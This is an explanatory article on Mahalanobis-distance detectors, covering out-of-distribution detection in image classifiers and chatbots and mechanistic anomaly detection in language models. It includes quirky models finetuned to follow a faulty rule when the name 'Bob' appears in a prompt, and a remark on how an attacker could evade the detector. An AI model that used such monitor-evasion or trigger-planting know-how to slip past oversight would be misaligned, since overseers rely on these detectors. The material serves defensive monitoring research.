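# Mahalanobis-distance detectors for out-of-distribution inputs and anomalous model behaviour

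## What the distance measures and how a detector is judged

A Mahalanobis-distance detector is a statistical test for inputs that produce unusual activations in a neural network. Activations are the numbers that the network's internal units produce on the way to an output. To build the detector, a researcher records the network's activations on a trusted set of inputs known to be normal, then fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to them. The detector flags any new input whose activations lie far from the centre of the Gaussian, relative to how widely the trusted activations spread in each direction.

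The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936. Lee and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2018, and researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, later applied it to language models that sometimes reach their answers in an untrustworthy way. This second task is different from the first and much harder to define.

### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

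The older task is detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the data used to fit the model or the detector. For image classifiers, *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) treats the task as deciding whether an image belongs to a class outside the known ones. For a classifier of dog breeds, a photograph of a wolf is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training data, and it is much harder to detect than a photograph of a brick wall, which is far-OOD. Chatbots have the same problem with requests that match none of the intents they can handle. A chatbot that detects such a request can ask a clarifying question instead of acting on a wrong guess.

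The newer task is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which uses a model's internals to flag outputs that the model produced for unusual reasons. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment. ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) is the problem of getting a model to report information that its internal computation contains.

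In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts what they will show over the next hour. Normally, the diamond will look undisturbed because it will still be there. But a thief might tamper with the cameras, or swap in a fake between two frames of video, and an accurate predictor would then predict the same pictures, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from the output alone. Christiano suggests collecting situations in which no one tampered with anything, finding the mechanism in the model that produces the prediction there, and calling that mechanism the normal reason. For a new input, one then checks whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction.

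Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond. On the trusted data, $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the question in mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from whatever drives the variation on the trusted data, and how much comes from something new. MAD and OOD detection can disagree about the same input, because a strange input can pass through the model in the ordinary way and an innocuous one can set off an unusual process. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give a version of the task that an experimenter can use, in which a defender has a trained model and a trusted set, knows nothing about the training process, and must decide whether each new output arises from mechanisms consistent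 with that set.

A Gaussian is a crude substitute for what Christiano was hoping for, an explanation of the model's behaviour in a formal sense that ARC had yet to define. The Gaussian describes which activation patterns were common on trusted inputs, but not why they occurred. Researchers who use it for MAD are betting that a different mechanism will produce activations that are rare on trusted inputs. Christiano also points out a problem that would affect even a perfect detector. If the trusted data include no robbery attempts, a clever defence that stops a robber also keeps the diamond on camera for an abnormal reason, so the detector may flag the defence as well as the tampering.

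### From activations to a distance

Suppose each input yields $D$ features, for instance the activations of one layer. The builder records the features of every trusted input, averages them to get the mean $\mu$, and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This is a $D \times D$ table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how two features vary together. A new input with features $x$ then has the squared Mahalanobis distance

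$$M^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

and the detector flags the input if this number exceeds a threshold. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, followed this recipe layer by layer on language models which they had finetuned to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others.

The link to the Gaussian is direct. The logarithm of its density at $x$ is

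$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M^2(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

and only the first term depends on $x$. Ranking inputs by their distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

Two features are enough to see what the inverse covariance does. Let both have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.9, so that on trusted inputs they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

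$$M^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

The point $(2, 2)$ has a squared distance of $0.8/0.19$, or about 4.2, while $(1, -1)$ has a squared distance of $3.8/0.19 = 20$. In ordinary distance, $(1, -1)$ is nearer to the mean, at 1.41 against 2.83, and neither of its coordinates is more than one standard deviation out. Its squared distance is larger because the combination of its coordinates is unusual. If the features were Gaussian, about 12% of trusted inputs would have a larger squared distance than $(2, 2)$, and about one in 22,000 would have a larger one than $(1, -1)$.

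The same result follows from the variance in each direction. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 0.1 along the opposite diagonal. The formula divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction, which gives $8/1.9$ for the first point and $2/0.1$ for the second. *ReMaD* (2026), which proposes a reduced-rank version of the distance, describes this as whitening the data, which means rotating and rescaling it until all features are uncorrelated with variance one, and then taking the ordinary distance.

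Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested how much correlations between features matter in real networks. They used photographs of manufactured objects and textures, some of them defective, and scored their detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With features from a late stage of an image classifier, ordinary distance from the mean reached 0.829. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised that to 0.851, and using the full covariance matrix, which also accounts for correlations, raised it to 0.967, so most of the gain came from the correlations.

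### Too many features, too few examples

The formula needs $\Sigma^{-1}$, which often does not exist. Three points in three-dimensional space always lie on a common plane, so a covariance matrix estimated from them has zero variance perpendicular to that plane, and inverting it would mean dividing by zero. In general, $n$ examples vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so with more features than trusted examples, the estimated variance is zero in some directions. Having slightly more examples than features helps little, because the inverse exists but the smallest variances are estimated far too low, and small errors in them cause large errors in the distance.

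Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of a poor covariance estimate. They finetuned a language model with 768 features on five example requests per intent, then used the same network to estimate the covariance once from 60 requests and once from about 30,000. AUROC was 0.85 with the small sample and 0.99 with the large one, so the low score came from the covariance estimate rather than the features. They blame the lack of an inverse for the small-sample covariance matrix, but this can be only part of the explanation, because most of the improvement had arrived by 400 requests, which are still too few to give an invertible 768-by-768 matrix.

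There are several usual remedies, and they treat the unseen directions quite differently.

- A pseudo-inverse inverts the variances that are not zero and gives the remaining directions no weight. An input that departs from the trusted set only in a direction where no trusted example varied then gets a distance of zero, which is an awkward property in an anomaly detector.
- Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

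$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\,I.$$

The fraction $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/D$ is the average variance. With $\rho = 0.1$, the value that Talur and colleagues chose, a direction with no observed variance is treated as having a tenth of the average variance. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that picks $\rho$ from the data.
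- Projection onto principal components keeps only the directions with the most variance and measures distance within them.

In the five-example setting, Talur and colleagues found that shrinkage beat the pseudo-inverse on all four of their test collections. The largest gap was 0.95 to 0.71, on a version with only three intents. Keeping the variances and ignoring all correlations did almost as well as shrinkage. Fifteen examples are too few to estimate the correlations among 768 features, so little is lost by ignoring them, and the finding does not contradict Rippel's result. On a collection with 150 intents and ten examples of each, 1,500 requests in all, the advantage of shrinkage disappeared.

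Researchers disagree about which principal components to keep. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) reports that, after pooling, it was enough to keep the components holding 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. *ReMaD* also drops the low-variance directions, on the ground that dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. Rippel and colleagues found that detection depended on those low-variance directions. Keeping the components with 95% of the variance cut their AUROC from 0.967 to 0.871, while keeping only the lowest-variance components, which held the last 1%, left it at 0.961.

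The two-feature example makes their result plausible. Its first component holds 95% of the variance, and a detector that kept only that component would give $(1,-1)$ a distance of zero. But a direction can have low variance either because trusted inputs really vary little along it or because the sample was too small to show how much they vary. The direction is the best place to look for anomalies in the first case but mostly adds noise in the second. A builder with few trusted examples cannot easily tell which case applies.

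Another option is to start with fewer features. Suppose a language model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations in each, and the trusted set has 1,000 inputs. If the builder condenses each layer to one number, the covariance matrix is 32 by 32, with 528 distinct entries, and 1,000 examples are easily enough to estimate it. The raw activations of a single layer need a matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions will have an estimated variance of zero. The problem is a shortage of data, not computing time. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports a few minutes at most for 10,000 features on a desktop processor. However, a detector that uses the condensed features will miss any anomaly that leaves the 32 numbers unchanged, even if it shows plainly in the raw activations.

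### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC summarises how well a score ranks anomalies above normal inputs across all thresholds, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. If the features are Gaussian, $M^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, so one can look up the distance that only, say, 5% of normal inputs would exceed and use it as the threshold.

In practice this works badly. Rippel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 4.6% with a small image network and got 19.3% on test images. When they aimed for 0.3%, they got 13.5%. They had enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, and without those copies the 0.3% target produced a rate of 99.8%. Dropping the low-variance components reduced the 19.3% to 10.1% but also lowered AUROC somewhat, which suggests that noise in those components contributed to the excess false positives.

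The more common method is to score some trusted inputs and set the threshold above, say, 95% of their scores. The builder must leave these inputs out of the fit, because examples in the fit get smaller distances than new ones do. In the extreme case, with at least as many features as examples and a pseudo-inverse, all $n$ examples in the fit generally get the same squared distance, $(n-1)^2/n$, however unusual they are.

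A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at any threshold one would want to use. In the experiment with 60 requests, where AUROC was 0.85, a threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-domain requests also flagged 38% of the legitimate ones. Raising the threshold until 95% of the legitimate requests passed also let through 75% of the out-of-domain ones. AUROC also depends on which anomalies the tester chose. Linderman and colleagues ran a benchmark with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the normal data, and measured an AUROC of 0.93 for the plain Mahalanobis score on far-OOD images and 0.79 on near-OOD ones.

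AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of the anomalies while falsely flagging 5% of the normal inputs. It raises 575 alarms, of which 80 are correct and 495 are false, so about 14% of its alarms are right. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUROC would be about 0.96, which would usually count as good. If half of the 10,000 inputs were anomalous, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 94% of its alarms, and its AUROC would be the same.

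Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who checked 575 inputs at random would expect to find about six anomalies, so finding 80 is a large improvement if checking takes little effort. If each alarm shuts down a system, 495 false alarms are probably intolerable, and the 20 anomalies that raised no alarm may matter more than either number.

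## Fitting the detector to an image classifier and correcting its faults

The features of a trained image classifier form one cluster per class, so a single Gaussian describes them poorly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class its own Gaussian, and most later image detectors build on their method.

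### The 2018 detector

The builder takes features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier's output, and averages them within each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, computed from each training image's deviation from its own class mean. The score of a new image with features $x$ is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$M^2(x) = \min_c M_c^2(x),$$

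where $M_c^2(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $\mu_c$ under the shared $\Sigma$.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by linking them to softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's final weighted sums into class probabilities. If every class is Gaussian with the same $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Other feature distributions lead to the same formula, so a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. But the algebra does show how a distance can add to the classifier's own confidence. Expanding $M_c^2(x)$ gives a term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities but remains in the distance. An image can therefore be far from every class and still get a confident prediction.

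The method has two further steps. The first alters the image $u$ before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class $\hat c$, works out how each pixel affects the distance to that class, and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that shortens it:

$$\hat u = u - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_u M_{\hat c}^2(x(u))\big).$$

It then measures the distance again. This helps only if the distance shrinks more for normal images than for OOD images, and Lee and colleagues did not explain why it should. The second step repeats the procedure at earlier layers and adds up the layers' scores, using weights from a logistic regression.

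Lee and colleagues added these steps one at a time to a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10. The OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The researchers compared the detector with maximum softmax probability, which flags images whose most likely class gets a low probability, and with ODIN, which refines that method by flattening the probabilities and perturbing the image.

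| Score | AUROC | OOD images caught when 95% of normal images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Distance alone | 0.939 | 55% |
| Distance with perturbation | 0.983 | 92% |
| Distance with layer weights | 0.984 | 91% |
| Distance with both | 0.991 | 96% |

The distance alone performed clearly worse than ODIN, so the method's lead came from the two extra steps, both of which need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and trained the layer weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 OOD images, which came from the same collection as the OOD test images. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that training a detector on the anomalies makes the task an ordinary two-class problem.

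The paper also reports results without that advantage, using adversarial images (normal images altered to fool the classifier) instead of OOD images for tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, AUROC against SVHN fell only slightly, from 0.991 to 0.955. With CIFAR-100, AUROC against LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, fell from 0.982 to 0.823, about level with ODIN's 0.819.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the detector on OOD datasets that had not been used to tune it. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC dropped from 0.974 to 0.719 on one dataset and from 0.979 to 0.688 on another. Lee and colleagues had measured 0.717 and 0.708 for the untuned softmax score with the same training and OOD datasets. The headline results from 2018 therefore describe a detector tuned on OOD data similar to the data it was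 tested on. According to Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, the field has since moved to using penultimate features alone, and "plain distance" below means that simpler version.

### Where the signal lies

Kamoi and Kobayashi also asked why the plain distance works when its assumptions look implausible. They split the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 network into principal components. A classifier restricted to the first nine components kept its full accuracy of 94.1%, while one restricted to the other 503 reached only 20.5%. For detecting SVHN, however, the distance had a higher AUROC on the other 503 components (0.941) than on the first nine (0.881), and it scored 0.939 on all of them. A single Gaussian fitted without class labels also scored 0.939. Most of the information that distinguished SVHN images was therefore in directions that the classifier hardly used, which agrees with Rippel's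 finding for defective objects.

House numbers are far-OOD for a network trained on animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD test, because the two datasets look alike except for the objects they show. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured an AUROC of 0.749 for the plain distance on this pair, below the 0.801 of maximum softmax probability. They also broke the distance down by principal component. The OOD images had larger distances than normal images along the 120 directions with the most variance, and about the same distances along all the others.

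So the signal was at the opposite end of the spectrum from where Kamoi and Kobayashi had found it. The results are compatible, since an image in an unfamiliar style and an unfamiliar object in a familiar style may affect different features. The most useful directions also depend on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many pretrained networks and found that some needed only a few high-variance directions for good detection, while others needed most of the spectrum or did best on its low-variance end.

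Uninformative directions make near-OOD inputs harder to detect because the distance sums the contributions from all directions. Suppose 500 directions carry no signal and each contributes the square of a standard normal variable. Their sum averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32. If OOD images add 20 in the informative directions, their total rises by less than two thirds of a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67.

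### The relative distance

Ren and colleagues removed this noise by subtraction. They fitted one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training data regardless of class, and defined the relative Mahalanobis distance as

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = M_c^2(x) - M_0^2(x),$$

where $M_0^2$ is the squared distance under the extra Gaussian. The score is again the minimum over classes. Writing out the logarithms of the two Gaussian densities gives

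$$\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_0(x)} = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) + \text{constant},$$

so the score is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better a particular class explains the image than the training data as a whole does.

To see what the subtraction removes, note that $\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. Take a direction $i$ in which images vary within a class by $\lambda_i$ and the class means vary by $b_i$. If the two covariance matrices share their principal directions, this direction contributes

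$$\frac{(x_i-\mu_{c,i})^2}{\lambda_i} - \frac{(x_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{\lambda_i+b_i}.$$

Where all classes have the same mean, $b_i$ is zero, so the two fractions are identical and the contribution is zero. This would remove the 500 noisy terms in the example above. When Ren and colleagues simulated such a case, with one informative direction among many, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.

On real data, the gain depended on how the network had been trained:

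| Normal data and network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained vision transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, same transformer after finetuning | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Chatbot requests, pretrained BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Chatbot requests, same BERT after finetuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomic sequences, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
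| Genomic sequences, finetuned BERT | 0.559 | 0.720 |

A vision transformer is an image network built like a language model, and BERT is an early language model. After finetuning on the normal data, the plain distance usually caught up. Ren and colleagues conjecture that finetuning removes the features that all classes share, leaving little to subtract. Janiak and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in networks that had not been finetuned on the normal data. The exception was genomics, where the plain distance did not catch up and became worse as training went on. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, so choosing the most accurate classifier would have produced a bad detector.

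The subtraction can make far-OOD inputs harder to detect. It cancels any direction in which the classes agree, however extreme the image is along it, and far-OOD inputs may well be extreme along such directions. Measurements by Müller and Hein give slight evidence of this. They set each detector to pass 95% of ImageNet images and measured the share of OOD images that also passed. On the network ConvNeXtV2, switching to the relative distance lowered that share from 30.3% to 28.1% for the near-OOD collection NINCO, but raised it from 30.4% to 33.2% for photographs of textures. On another network, SwinV2, the switch lowered the share for both, though far more for NINCO.

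### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The relative distance still assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on networks where the distance performs poorly. If a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, the lengths of its feature vectors would all be close to one value. In SwinV2 the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes.

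Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a vision transformer and found that these also differed, by more than sampling error could produce. Some classes had more variance than average in nearly every direction, and others had less.

For example, if two equally common classes have 100 features each, and every feature has variance 1 in the first class and 4 in the second, the shared variance estimate is 2.5. Normal images then have an average squared distance of 40 in the first class and 160 in the second. A threshold that passes most of the second class will also pass an OOD image that lies far outside the first.

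Müller and Hein found that images with long feature vectors got large distances and images with short ones got small distances, whether or not they were OOD. This explains why the detector often mistook plain black or single-colour images for normal ones. Such images contain so little that they tend to produce weak activations, and therefore short feature vectors.

The Mahalanobis++ correction divides every feature vector by its length, both before fitting the means and covariance and when scoring a new image, so that only the vector's direction matters. This brings the features closer to both assumptions without fully satisfying either. The distribution within each class moved towards a Gaussian, and a measure of how far class variances depart from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2.

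Normalising the features cut the average share of OOD images that passed the Mahalanobis detector from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, and so ended up behind the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. With SwinV2, the detector failed on ten of 17 kinds of synthetic image, mostly noise, when the features were not normalised. Mahalanobis++, which normalises them, failed on none.

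Detection got worse on three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose feature lengths already roughly matched those expected under a Gaussian, so there was little to correct. On the larger one, the share of OOD images that the detector accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

Janiak and colleagues vary the degree of normalisation by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the plain Mahalanobis distance, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best $\beta$ differed between networks, and they estimate it from the geometry of the features, using only normal data. The estimated $\beta$ usually performed better than either fixed setting.

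### Distances to the other classes

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, keep the normalised features and use information that the minimum discards. A normal image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, whereas an OOD image is more often at a middling distance from many. They therefore subtract a multiple of the variance of the class distances from the anomaly score:

$$S(x) = \min_c M_c^2(x) - \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[M_c^2(x)\big].$$

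Suppose there are ten classes and two images each have a squared distance of 40 to the nearest one. If the first image has a squared distance of 100 to each of the other nine classes, the variance of its ten squared distances is 324. If the second has a squared distance of 60 to each of the other nine, its variance is 36, so it gets the higher anomaly score. Mahalanobis++ would rank the two images equally.

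MahaVar is justified by neural collapse, in which the features of a well-trained classifier cluster tightly around class means that are all equally far apart. It does not correct either Gaussian assumption. Fitting $C$ equally spaced means requires at least $C-1$ feature dimensions. A vision transformer with 768 features has too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and MahaVar improved AUROC over Mahalanobis++ by only 0.003 on that model, compared with 0.012 on a ResNet-50 with about 2,000 features.

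Kim and Yoon tested the scores on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, and averaged AUROC over all its OOD datasets. The CIFAR rows below are for a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet row is an average over three networks.

| Normal data | Maximum softmax probability | Plain distance | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.787 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
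| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 |

The plain distance came last in every row, behind even a score that needs no fitting. Normalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the variance term adds about 0.01 or less. The variance term also brings back a milder form of the 2018 problem, because Kim and Yoon choose $\alpha$ on validation data that include OOD images. Their version without $\alpha$ scored 0.884 on ResNet-50, against 0.882 for the tuned one.

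At a usable threshold, one that passes 95% of normal images, even the best score in the CIFAR-100 row also passes 68% of OOD images. Improving the network can help more than improving the score. In Müller and Hein's own CIFAR-100 tests, Mahalanobis++ passed 73% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 19% with a small vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection. The plain distance on that transformer passed 26%, far fewer than any score they tried on the ResNet-18.

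### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also claimed success against adversarial images, which they made with four attacks. The simplest, FGSM, shifts every pixel once in the direction that increases the classifier's error. BIM repeats that step, DeepFool looks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, and CW (after Carlini and Wagner) searches for a very small change that causes a misclassification. For each attack, they trained the layer weights on a tenth of the test images and their altered versions, and tested the detector on the rest.

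On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and BIM attacks, 0.958 for CW and 0.916 for DeepFool. The best earlier detector, which scores an image by its distances to its nearest neighbours, reached 0.822 on CW. When the weights were fitted only on FGSM images, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.939 on CW and 0.781 on DeepFool.

EleutherAI got a much lower number in an exploratory test, an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, varying with the layer. It fitted the plain distance to activations on trusted images, whereas Lee's detector also used the image perturbation and learned from examples of attacks which layers to rely on, so the two results are hard to compare directly. On a robust classifier, one trained to withstand adversarial changes, EleutherAI's detector did no better than chance. This is possibly because such training stops small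 changes to an image from making the activations unusual, so an image that still fools the classifier produces activations like those of ordinary images in the wrong class. EleutherAI did not test this explanation.

The attacks in Lee's tests were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. A NIPS reviewer doubted that the results would last, but expected this detector to be harder to fool than earlier ones because an attack has to look normal at several layers at once. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider the score similar to an older detector based on principal components, and cite a report by Carlini and Wagner that attackers can evade detectors of that generation fairly easily. EleutherAI also did not test whether its detector resists attack. An attacker who knows the detector could start with the 2018 perturbation step, which already computes how to change an image's pixels to reduce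 its Mahalanobis distance.

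## Fitting the detector to a language model

Image detectors fit a Gaussian to each class, but requests to a general-purpose assistant do not divide naturally into classes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) fitted a single Gaussian to a language model's activations on ordinary requests and scored harmful requests by their distance from it.

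### Harmful requests as outliers

The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had two collections of conversations between crowdworkers and language models. In the helpfulness collection, the workers asked for help with tasks such as answering questions or editing documents. In the harmlessness collection, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. The researchers used the helpfulness collection as the trusted set. A good detector would score harmful requests higher than helpful requests left out of the fit.

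Such a detector needs no examples of harm, so it does not depend on which kinds of harm researchers happened to collect. It might also flag requests that are strange but harmless. This is OOD detection rather than MAD, because the anomaly is in the request, not in how the model arrives at its answer.

Bai and colleagues tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, one layer at a time. Larger models gave better detection, and in the large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers.

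A few harmful examples improved detection far more than a better Gaussian could. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the same activations with ten harmful examples, copying each one until the harmful class was as large as the helpful class. AUROC rose to 0.94 on the largest model. On the smallest, which has 13 million parameters, it reached 0.86, about the same as the Gaussian on a model 4,000 times larger. However, the classifier learns from particular examples of harm, so it may be less likely to catch unfamiliar kinds, which the Gaussian was mainly meant to do.

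### The diagonal-subtracted score

The figure of 0.85 does not come from the plain distance. Bai and colleagues wanted something like the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian for all the training data from the distance to a class. Without classes, they could not compute it. They kept the idea of subtracting a cruder Gaussian, and chose one that ignores correlations:

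$$S(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variances on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and is zero elsewhere. The researchers named the result the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It had a higher AUROC than the plain distance at every layer of every model they tested.

The score is again a likelihood ratio. If $p$ is the density of the full Gaussian and $p_{\text{diag}}$ that of the Gaussian without correlations, then

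$$\log\frac{p_{\text{diag}}(x)}{p(x)} = \tfrac12 S(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The score is high for inputs that break the usual correlations between features, meaning inputs that would be much less surprising if the features were independent.

To see what it ignores, rescale every feature to variance one, so that $\Sigma$ becomes the correlation matrix. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along its $i$-th principal direction, and $z_i$ the input's displacement from the mean in that direction. The score becomes

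$$S(x) = \sum_i z_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i} - 1\right).$$

The plain distance has the same form with a weight of $1/\lambda_i$, so the subtraction lowers every weight by one. This has little effect where $\lambda_i$ is small, since a weight of 100 becomes 99. A feature that is uncorrelated with all the others has $\lambda_i = 1$ and gets a weight of zero, which removes some noise. But along a direction in which several features rise and fall together, $\lambda_i$ exceeds one and the weight becomes negative, so moving further from the mean in that direction lowers the anomaly score.

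In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the point $(1,-1)$, which goes against the correlation, has a plain squared distance of 20 and a diagonal-subtracted score of 18. The point $(3,3)$ fits the correlation but lies three standard deviations out on both features. Its plain squared distance is 9.5, which fewer than 1% of trusted inputs would exceed, but its diagonal-subtracted score is $9.5 - 18 = -8.5$. The mean scores 0, so a detector using the diagonal-subtracted score would treat $(3,3)$ as more normal than the mean.

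The score will miss harmful requests that produce ordinary combinations of activations to an extreme degree, but this matters little if most harmful requests produce unusual combinations instead. The improvement at every layer suggests that unusual combinations mattered more in this data, although Bai and colleagues justified the formula by analogy with the relative distance rather than by analysing the activations.

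### Models with two ways of answering

A test of MAD needs ordinary questions that a model sometimes answers by the wrong method. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built such a test by finetuning "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contains "Bob".

The researchers wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to a model's weights, to disturb the model's existing knowledge as little as possible.

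Bob's rules imitate systematic mistakes. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he would accept $25 + 31 = 66$. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers yes if it lies east of Greenwich. His answers often agree with Alice's. He is right about Berlin, for instance, but for a bad reason. Such cases make MAD different from checking answers, and in this test a correct answer in a Bob context still counts as an anomaly.

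Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. The easiest quarter of the questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. This split imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The imitation is imperfect, since city population, for example, did not predict how well the models answered.

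### One probe per layer

Mallen and Belrose did not fit the Gaussian to raw activations. They first reduced each layer to one number, with a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the answer from the activations. The procedure has three steps:

1. At every layer, train a probe on Alice's easy questions to predict whether the correct answer is true or false. Three of the six kinds of probe, including those that the table of results below compares, use the activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt.
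2. Run all the probes on a question and join their outputs into one vector. The outputs are log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to "true".
3. Fit a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance.

The detector uses only one number per layer, so the covariance matrix is small enough to estimate well from a few thousand questions. Training the probes requires correct answers to the trusted questions, but the builder needs no examples of Bob's behaviour.

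The probes all predict the same thing, so their log-odds should mostly rise and fall together on trusted questions. The detector should then give a large distance to a question whose log-odds conflict across layers, much as it does to the point $(1,-1)$ in the two-feature example. In another experiment, Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's questions and ran them on Bob's. In middle layers, the probes mostly still predicted the correct answer even though the model would output Bob's. In later layers, some probes predicted the model's output instead. A Bob question could therefore produce log-odds that point to "true" in the middle of the network and "false" near the end.

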